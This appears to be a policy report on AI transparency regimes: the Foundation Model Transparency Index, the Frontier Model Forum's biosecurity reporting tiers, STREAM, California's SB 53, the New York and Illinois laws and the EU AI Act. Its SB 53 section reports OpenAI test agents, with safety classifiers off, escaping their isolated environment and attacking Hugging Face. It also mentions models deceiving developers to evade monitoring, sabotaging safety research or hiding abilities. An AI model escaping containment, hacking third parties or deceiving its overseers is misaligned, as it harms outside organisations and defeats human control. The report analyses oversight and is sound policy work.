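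The Foundation Model Transparency Index team replied, in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, that a developer with open weights scores on six indicators. EleutherAI checked and found that GPT-4 had scored on five of the six even though OpenAI had not released its weights, so the critics had the stronger argument.

The 2023 paper also acknowledged that companies can treat transparency as a game. Wan and colleagues admit that past editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful, which is why the 2025 indicators are stricter. But every indicator still counts equally, so a company gains as much by publishing an organisation chart, or the amount of water it used in training, as by publishing a risk evaluation. The team could weight the indicators, but it would then have to decide whether the novelist's needs or the hospital's matter more.

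Other assessments give quite different results. OpenAI came seventh of 13 in the 2025 index. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores what companies disclose about models after deployment, ranked OpenAI first of nine, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta last, with eight. *MÖVE* (2026) assessed 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the documentation criteria in the EU's AI Act, and two of OpenAI's open models tied for third. The average score in *MÖVE* was 64%, far above the index's 41. The studies looked at different models and asked different questions, and a company that wants to appear transparent can cite the most favorable result.

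The scores also do not show whether a developer's disclosures are true. The scorers check whether an answer contains what the indicator requires, and they have no access to the company's records. A developer that reported half its real carbon emissions in a plausible format would get the same point as an honest one. The indicators on reproducing tests are a partial exception, because they require the code and prompts that outsiders need to run a test again. In 2025 only AI21 Labs and IBM met the indicator for capability tests, and only IBM met the one for risk tests. The 2023 paper gives a sensible general answer, which is that transparency needs independent auditors and outside experts to be of much use.

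Finally, the index gives credit only for public information. Bommasani and colleagues chose this rule so that others could reproduce their scores and companies would have a reason to be open with everyone. As a result, a developer that gives its complete training records only to a regulator earns no more for them than one that shows them to nobody. The 2025 edition addresses this slightly by letting a company earn a point for disclosing that a third party has direct access to its training data, or for naming the outsiders who tested the model before release. The index then records that private access exists, but not what the outsiders found.

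Companies that withhold information increasingly say so. Anthropic gave the same statement for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Google declined on 30 and gave specific reasons for some of them, arguing, for example, that exact compute figures, combined with details of a model's architecture and data, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a refusal zero even if the reason is good, the same score as for silence. The Model Openness Framework is stricter, counting a component only if the developer releases it to everyone under a suitable licence. Neither system would give Google credit for sharing its compute figures with a government in confidence.

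## The Frontier Model Forum's three reporting tiers for biological evaluations

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published an issue brief titled *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. Some of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. In others, experts try to get harmful help from the model, or researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not. The brief proposes sorting the information from these tests into three tiers: public, trusted networks and private.

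The Forum is a non-profit that began in 2023. According to its *Our mission*, member companies fund it, their representatives oversee it, and it does not lobby. Its board members come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) states that biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies met regularly to discuss tests and safeguards, and that these meetings informed the brief. The Forum presents the tiers as its members' "preliminary thinking" and expects to revise them.

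The members were therefore helping to decide how much they should publish about their own products. A narrow public tier lets them avoid publishing embarrassing results and keeps their methods from competitors. One of the brief's reasons for keeping training data private, "proprietary concerns", is unrelated to biology. But developers know these tests well, and they would deserve some of the blame if a careless report helped an attacker. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was creating an AI standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026), and the same conflict of interest will arise there. The three companies plan to run it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

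### What belongs in each tier

The brief lists 18 kinds of information and stars the eight whose tier may change with the test result. The right-hand column contains the starred items.

| Tier and readers | Usual contents | Contents that may change tier with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public: anyone | Research question, scientific domain, general method, methods and results of public benchmarks, profile of human participants, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
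| Trusted networks: government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Detailed method | Full threat model, detailed analysis, model enhancements |
| Private: the developer, evaluators and, where appropriate, government agencies | Training data, private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities |

A threat model describes who might do harm, by what route, and how an AI model would help them. Model enhancements are techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model.

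Under the Forum's precautionary rule, developers should share information with a wider readership only when they have "high confidence" that this will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. An attention hazard arises when a report alerts people to a possible misuse, even if it contains no instructions. When experts are unsure, the information should therefore stay with its current readers. The brief gives no test for "high confidence" and does not name anyone to apply one.

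It also has no procedure for admitting people to a trusted network. Members of the Frontier Model Forum formed one such network in March 2025, when they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported progress on it a year later. But the agreement's signatories are developers, so an independent virologist who wanted to check a safety claim would still need an invitation.

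Private datasets belong in the private tier, but the brief allows evaluators to share them with trusted networks in some cases. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio makes the 322 questions of its Virology Capabilities Test available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Details of a vulnerability can also move to a wider tier once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

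### One test with two results

In a hypothetical uplift study, a developer recruits 80 people with no laboratory training. Half can use its new model, and the other half can use only a search engine. Each person writes a plan for a harmless experiment that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one, and experts score the plans out of 100. Whatever the result, the public tier includes the research question, the general design, the participants' background and the study's limitations.

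Suppose first that people with the model score 34 on average and those without it score 33. The developer can name the model, publish both averages and an example task, and explain how the experts marked the plans. Trusted networks also get the full threat model, the detailed method and the techniques the developer used to enhance the model. The developer keeps the complete set of tasks private.

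Now suppose that the people with the model average 61. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that when a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only high-level information, such as the overall risk level. The public might learn that the risk is "high", but not the averages or which tasks the model helped with. Trusted networks could still get the analysis. If participants had also found a phrase that bypasses the model's refusals, only those who could fix the problem or defend against it would receive the phrase.

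The brief is unclear on whether the developer should name the model in this second case. It recommends naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help, but elsewhere it advises against identifying a model with an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. Both passages apply to a released model with an unfixed weakness. A system card has to name its model, so to follow the second passage its writers would have to leave out the finding.

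Some experts the Forum consulted want more openness about the first result than the second. They argue that outsiders should thoroughly review any claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and that publishing the details is less risky if the capability really is absent. The first part of this argument is strong, because a wrong claim of safety could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The second part assumes that the claim is right, which is what the reviewers are supposed to check. If the model has the capability and the testers failed to draw it out, a detailed report could help someone else do so.

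### What a missing result reveals

If developers withhold only bad results, readers can learn something from the withholding itself. Suppose developers run the uplift study on 100 models, readers know this, and 20 models do badly. If developers publish only the 80 good results, readers can infer that the other 20 models did badly.

Developers also have other reasons to withhold results, such as protecting a testing method. Suppose they also withhold a quarter of the 80 good results, so that 40 results are missing and 20 of those are bad. A reader who sees that a model's result is missing should then raise the estimated chance that it is bad from 20% to 50%. An attacker can make the same calculation to learn which models are worth trying.

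Publishing the overall risk level, as the Forum suggests, is more honest than saying nothing, but smaller omissions can still reveal information. If a developer normally names the branch of biology it tested but writes only "biology" for one model, readers may guess that the branch is sensitive. The Forum allows developers to leave out the branch when the results warrant it, even though the scientific domain has no star.

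A developer could avoid such signals by deciding before the test what it will publish and keeping to that list regardless of the result. However, a list that is safe to follow even after the worst result may be too short to support a claim that the model is harmless. Disclosing more to support such claims, as some experts want, would therefore let readers infer more when a developer withholds details. No rule fully satisfies both aims, although an outside assessor who sees every result could confirm a reassuring claim without publishing the sensitive details.

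### The disagreement over model enhancements

Testers can enhance a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected data) or by adding scaffolding (software that lets it use tools or work through a task in several steps). The experts disagreed about whether developers should publish the details of these methods. Publishing them could help readers interpret a low score, which means little if the testers barely tried to enhance the model, but details of a working technique could also help someone misuse the model.

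Many of the experts favoured publishing enhancements, but the Forum did not find enough consensus to put them in the public tier. Under the precautionary rule, it settles such disagreements in favour of the narrower readership. As a compromise, the brief suggests that developers might publish the number of hours they spent on enhancement, or general principles such as whether the model could use tools.

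That compromise is useful but limited. A reader told "We spent 400 hours" learns that the developer made an effort, but not whether it tried the methods a capable attacker would use. General descriptions of ordinary techniques seem unlikely to help attackers much, since many are already public. Disclosing a new method for defeating a particular model's safeguards calls for much more caution. A single category for enhancements treats these two kinds of information too similarly.

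### The STREAM standard asks for more

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a more detailed standard for public reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Most of them work at research and evaluation organisations such as METR and SecureBio, and they consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria on what a test measures, how the testers ran it and what the results mean. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

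| Subject | The Forum's tiers | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks | Public description of the type of attacker, the route of misuse and the capability of concern |
| Example question | One public example, redacted if necessary | One public example with an answer, redacted if necessary |
| Model enhancements | Trusted networks, with general points possibly public | Public list of methods for each test, with more detail for full credit |
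| Scores that would suggest danger | No specific request | Public, with a note on whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Statistical uncertainty | Public discussion of limitations | Public uncertainty measures and number of test runs |
| Sensitive details | Shared with a narrower group | Shared with an independent third party, whose statement appears in the report |

STREAM and the Forum may differ less on threat models than they appear to. STREAM's sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree. The Forum does not define a "fully specified" threat model, so its public tier might allow a description this general.

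The last row shows a more important difference. Under the Forum's scheme, a developer can send its methods to a trusted network without the public learning who received them or what they thought. STREAM lets a developer omit the same details but requires public confirmation that an independent body has seen them. This is an improvement because it gives readers some evidence without exposing the material. It would also add little work for developers who already share these details with a government institute.

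STREAM, written mostly by outsiders, also calls for developers to redact hazardous questions and keep some techniques private, which suggests that the Forum's limits on disclosure are not purely self-serving. It differs from the Forum mainly on how much detail about methods readers need before they can believe a result. STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a thorough report on a badly designed test could earn full marks.

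### How system cards compare

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard all three researchers had helped write. The cards were among the most detailed of the time. For each of 16 of the 23 criteria in the researchers' tally, at least one card met the criterion partly or fully. No card met any of the other seven.

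Individual tests scored lower than this combined figure. The best-reported test in the o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and the best-reported one in the Claude card met 11 of 23. No test in the Gemini card met more than five of 19. The companies published these cards before STREAM existed, so the scores show what was missing, not that any company broke a promise.

The three cards do depart from the Forum's own tiers by omitting example questions. The brief recommends that every benchmark report include one, redacted if necessary, but Reed and colleagues found none. All three companies belong to the Forum and published their cards one to three months after the brief. The developers may have worried about security, or about the question ending up in later models' training data, but a single redacted example carries little risk on either count, and the Forum had already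 judged it suitable for the public.

The missing details can change how readers interpret a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models picked one correct answer from several. When SecureBio later required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that the earlier scores did not show. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

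No one seems to have scored system cards from 2026 in a comparable way. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) recorded that Anthropic described its test set-up, human and AI comparison scores, and thresholds for ruling a danger in or out. STREAM calls for these details, but the indicator does not show whether Anthropic's were complete.

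Public scores have also become less informative. Models quickly reached near-perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The Forum wants developers to report public benchmarks in full, but readers can't tell from a benchmark which new model is more dangerous when every new model does well on it. Harder tests are more useful, but many of them are private.

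Outside assessors have published some of this evidence. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off, and reported that the model exceeded all expert human scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Results were strong but less conclusive on tasks the model had to carry out itself. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found high capability across all its biology benchmarks for a later OpenAI model. These reports show that assessors can sometimes name the model and publish more than a risk level, even when the result is worrying. SecureBio plans to keep publishing its own reports "when necessary and helpful", but this rule is so flexible that readers cannot tell what a missing report means.

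## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed it

California turned several of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals only with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly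 wrong medical advice falls outside the law. Most questions about training data also fall outside it, and California covers those in a separate law, AB 2013.

### Two classes of developer

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

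A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold has to publish a short report when it releases the model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a safety framework. The start-up would risk little by ignoring its duties, because the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. However, an employee punished for reporting a danger could still sue the start-up.

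A large developer risks the penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. The duty to follow the framework is the biggest change from the voluntary commitments, since a company that broke those risked only its reputation. But each company still writes its own framework, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

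Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027. Outsiders usually cannot tell which models these are. SB 53 partly accounts for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company.

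### Who receives what, and when

| Reader | Information | Which developers | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework | Large | At all times, with a yearly review; material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days |
| Public | Basic transparency report: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, contact details | All frontier | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
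| Public | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large | Same as above |
| Office of Emergency Services | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident report | All frontier | Within 15 days of discovery |
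| An appropriate authority, such as the police | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | All frontier | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company | An employee's report of a serious danger or a violation | Employees of all frontier developers | When the employee has reasonable cause |
| Legislature and governor | Anonymised summaries of incidents and employee reports | Written by the state | Every year from January 2027 |

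SB 53 is a graduated disclosure policy with legal force, though people in California don't call it that. Developers must publish summaries and send confidential reports to a state office, both on a set schedule.

The timetable removes some of the vagueness that made the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute hard to settle. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, and the law has no exception for "experimental" releases. If the law had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had exceeded the compute threshold, Google would have needed a report on the first day. The report can be brief, however, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

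Developers that redact a published document must keep the unredacted text for five years. This preserves evidence for a later lawsuit but gives regulators no routine way to check whether a redaction was justified.

The private level requires little detail. An incident report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The internal-use reports summarize assessments that the developer chose to make, and the law largely does not specify what they must contain. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

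SB 53's whistleblower rules provide another route for disclosure by protecting employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to the right person inside the company, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. An accountant who happened to discover a falsified test would not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law might still protect them.

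### Trust but verify

The phrase most often used to describe SB 53, "trust but verify", comes from the 2025 California report, in which Bommasani and colleagues based their principles on that ethos. If a state writes detailed safety rules too early, it may make developers follow practices that turn out to be useless, but if it waits for proof, the harm may come first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains how SB 53 tries to avoid both mistakes. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then check the claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

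The law follows the first half of this plan much more closely than the second. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute doesn't require any agency to inspect models or compare a company's reports with its records, so the state is trusting companies and investigating if something looks wrong.

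A California State Assembly committee analysis describes amendments that added the report's recommendations to the bill, including a duty to disclose when a model exceeds a capability threshold and what the developer did in response. The final law is slightly less demanding and requires summaries of risk assessments, their results and the other steps the developer took under its framework.

Industry's influence on SB 53 is harder to measure. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would have applied only to the largest developers, requiring them to publish a safety framework and a system card and making it illegal for them to lie about their compliance. SB 53 contains all of these ideas, and Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. Anthropic's suggested revenue threshold of around $100 million also matched the figure in the committee's amendments, though the legislature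 later settled on $500 million. But the larger developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards, and the California report had recommended more transparency a month before Anthropic's proposal, so the overlap doesn't prove that lawmakers copied the company. SB 53 also went further than Anthropic's proposal by including incident reports and confidential summaries of internal use.

Rules that companies accept are more likely to pass, and the companies know which documents they can produce. But a law that mostly requires what the leading developers already do will change their behaviour less.

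### What the first year showed

The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so the public does not yet know how many reports arrived in 2026 or whether the quarterly summaries were any good.

Ziosi and her co-writers consider the law a "critical first step". They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also helped write the 2025 California report, and some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports. Their involvement and general sympathy for the law make their criticism of the incident rules more persuasive.

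Companies have changed their documentation in response to the state laws. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 that it designed to match the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Mondaq. A common document makes comparison easier, but it provides little evidence of whether the company's conduct changed.

The first public accusation of a violation came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. At this level, its Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI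 safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

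OpenAI's reading is possible, but clarifying a safety promise in the same document that announces the model is a poor way to earn trust. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days if the clarification materially changed the framework, but not if it only explained the existing text. The statute does not define "material", and the developer is the first to decide whether a change qualifies.

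A court might find a violation even if it accepted that OpenAI had been honest. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but the clause that penalises a company for breaking its own framework has no such exception. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The dispute is still some evidence that public filings work, because The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published framework and system card and identify a specific inconsistency. The card also included more than the law requires, such as an explanation of how users can limit the websites that the coding agent may visit. But outsiders couldn't test the model's autonomy with the company's own evidence, and the case depends on that.

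### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, according to Arnold and Llerena. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet through a software vulnerability, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

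KQED reports that Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own.

This looks like the sort of event that an incident-reporting law exists for. Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The definition of a critical safety incident shows why. It has four parts:

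1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

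The first three parts do not fit, because the public accounts describe no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. OpenAI plausibly did lose control of its models, but the third part covers loss of control only if somebody is hurt.

It is less clear whether the fourth part applies. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking against a practice target, so an escape from the test and an attack on another company arguably fall outside the exception. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, and the law includes no method for measuring a "materially increased" risk. Snow's reading is reasonable, but he was describing his office's view, and a court could read the fourth part more broadly.

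Even a duty to report would have had limited effect. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that notices at once. OpenAI could have waited until early August to send a short confidential statement to a state office, and the law would have given the public only a line in an anonymised report the following year. The details came out because Hugging Face and OpenAI published them and outside investigators wrote their own reports.

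SB 53's other duties do not fill this gap. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report for the unreleased model, because it had not deployed the model. The safety framework has to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The quarterly summaries might have mentioned the danger, but only if OpenAI had assessed it.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had opposed it. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked for mandatory monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. One expert told Fortune (2026) that such rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering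 competitors. That suspicion is fair, but the proposal addresses a real gap in the law. It should also require developers to report what the monitoring finds.

Other officials, in 15 states without a law like SB 53, turned to older laws. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They demanded that it preserve records of the attack and any earlier ones, and that it stop tests of this kind until it could show they were safe.

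California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Engadget, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that he wants $2,500 per violation, better monitoring and secure test environments. The complaint also alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents, according to *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026). If these allegations are even roughly right, a rule that requires reports only after death or enormous damage would miss nearly all of the useful warnings.

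### The delayed notice to Australia

The delayed notice to Australia about its Medicare portal, also in 2026, raises a different problem with SB 53. The law does not require anyone to tell a system's owner that a model has entered it. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and foreign governments are not among the bodies to which the office may forward them.

If the model in the Medicare case reached the portal without injuring anyone, the case would meet the definition of a critical safety incident only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth part of the definition describes. In that case, the developer could have waited until the fifteenth day to report to California, and could have done so without telling the Australian government.

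The 24-hour rule is slightly more promising, because the developer has to tell whichever authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", and an Australian agency might conceivably qualify. But the duty applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so it might cover a model that shut down emergency prescriptions but would not cover one that looked at billing records.

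Privacy law could matter more if personal data were exposed. According to CNA, all 50 US states require companies to notify people after certain data breaches, but the rules differ by state. Australian patients would mainly depend on Australian law. CNA also notes that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in a test if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers. A rule that covered both 2026 cases would need a simpler trigger, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and would have to name that organisation as a recipient of the disclosure.

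### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, differed considerably from SB 53 when the legislature passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026, according to IAPP. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that the final version has largely the same scope as California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

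*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences between the two states' laws minor but meaningful. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. Mondaq lists whistleblower protections in all three states, but New York's amended act does not appear to have a section like California's, which would leave employees in New York to rely on general labour law.

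Illinois went further than California with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It uses California's two thresholds and requires much the same framework and transparency report. From 2028, large frontier developers must also hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, the first such requirement in the country, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. Most of the other duties also start in 2028, but the ban on false statements and the annual filings on each company's identity and ownership start in 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

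The audits add a proper private level of disclosure to the policy. According to National Law Review, the public gets a redacted summary of each audit, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General get the full report. Hunton says the agency and Attorney General get summarised and redacted reports, which would be much less useful because officials would see no more than the public and couldn't check the redactions.

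Auditors under SB 315 check whether a company followed its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. For GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's private evidence on autonomy and given an independent reading of the disputed sentence, which would have been a real improvement. But an auditor could also approve a company whose commitments were very weak, as long as it kept them all.

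It is also unclear who will do this work. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion article, points out that the law requires auditors to be competent and bars those who share a financial interest with the developer, but sets up no licence, register or disciplinary board. Accounting firms know how to check compliance but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that experience, but they mostly test models rather than certify companies. The article overstates one obstacle by treating research relationships between evaluators and developers as forbidden. The law, as the article describes it, forbids a shared financial interest, which a research relationship need not involve. Still, an evaluator that earns much of its income from the company it audits would be a doubtful choice even if the law allowed it.

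Illinois's law would probably not have required a report of the Hugging Face attack either, because the kinds of incident it covers, as Hunton describes them, closely resemble California's. Its deadlines are shorter, 72 hours in most cases and 24 when lives are at risk, but they apply only to incidents that must be reported. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by investigating slowly.

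The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a sound argument for flexible safety frameworks but a weaker defence of the incident definitions, which could be broadened to cover break-ins at other companies without prescribing any particular technology.

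### Could federal law replace them?

No federal statute had displaced the state laws by November 2026, when the Carnegie report described federal policymakers as still grappling with the same questions. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict.

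In June 2026, OpenAI suggested that Congress copy the main state requirements into federal law and then preempt the states, which it called "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI's August request to California could therefore affect federal law too, since a stronger state law might become the model for a national one.

The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the draft's transparency and incident rules resemble those of California and New York, and that it would add independent auditors under a federal agency. The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft would not override the state laws.

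The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Amuse on X that supports a single national rule, says the bill's preemption of state law would be targeted and have exceptions. The bill would also create a third class of "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Federally licensed organisations would judge whether these companies' frameworks are adequate to control catastrophic risk, which the Illinois audits do not assess. For disclosure, such a bill could be worth the loss of some state rules. If Congress instead preempted the states and kept only the published frameworks, outsiders would lose the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

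The White House has meanwhile continued with voluntary agreements. In October 2026, it and several leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. A voluntary document cannot preempt a state law, so developers that sign it must still submit their reports to California.

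## The European Union's split between regulator, customer and public

The European Union's AI Act sets separate disclosures for regulators, firms that build products on a developer's model, and the public. California's confidential filings go to one state office on a schedule, whereas European regulators must request much of the information they receive.

The rules apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale, and gives its developer further duties. The Commission is reviewing this threshold, which is a tenth of California's.

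These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), models already on the market when the duties began have a transitional period. The Digital Omnibus, a law of July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the original dates for general-purpose models.

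### One model, three sets of documents

*Article 53* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires a developer to prepare three things:

- Technical documentation, which it gives on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and to national authorities, which supervise most other AI systems.
- Information for firms that build the model into their own products. A company that makes a chatbot for hospitals, for example, has to understand what the underlying model can and can't do.
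- A public summary of the content used for training.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into detailed instructions. According to The Decoder, thirteen independent experts wrote it with comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission published it in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can demonstrate compliance by following it, and others have to do so some other way.

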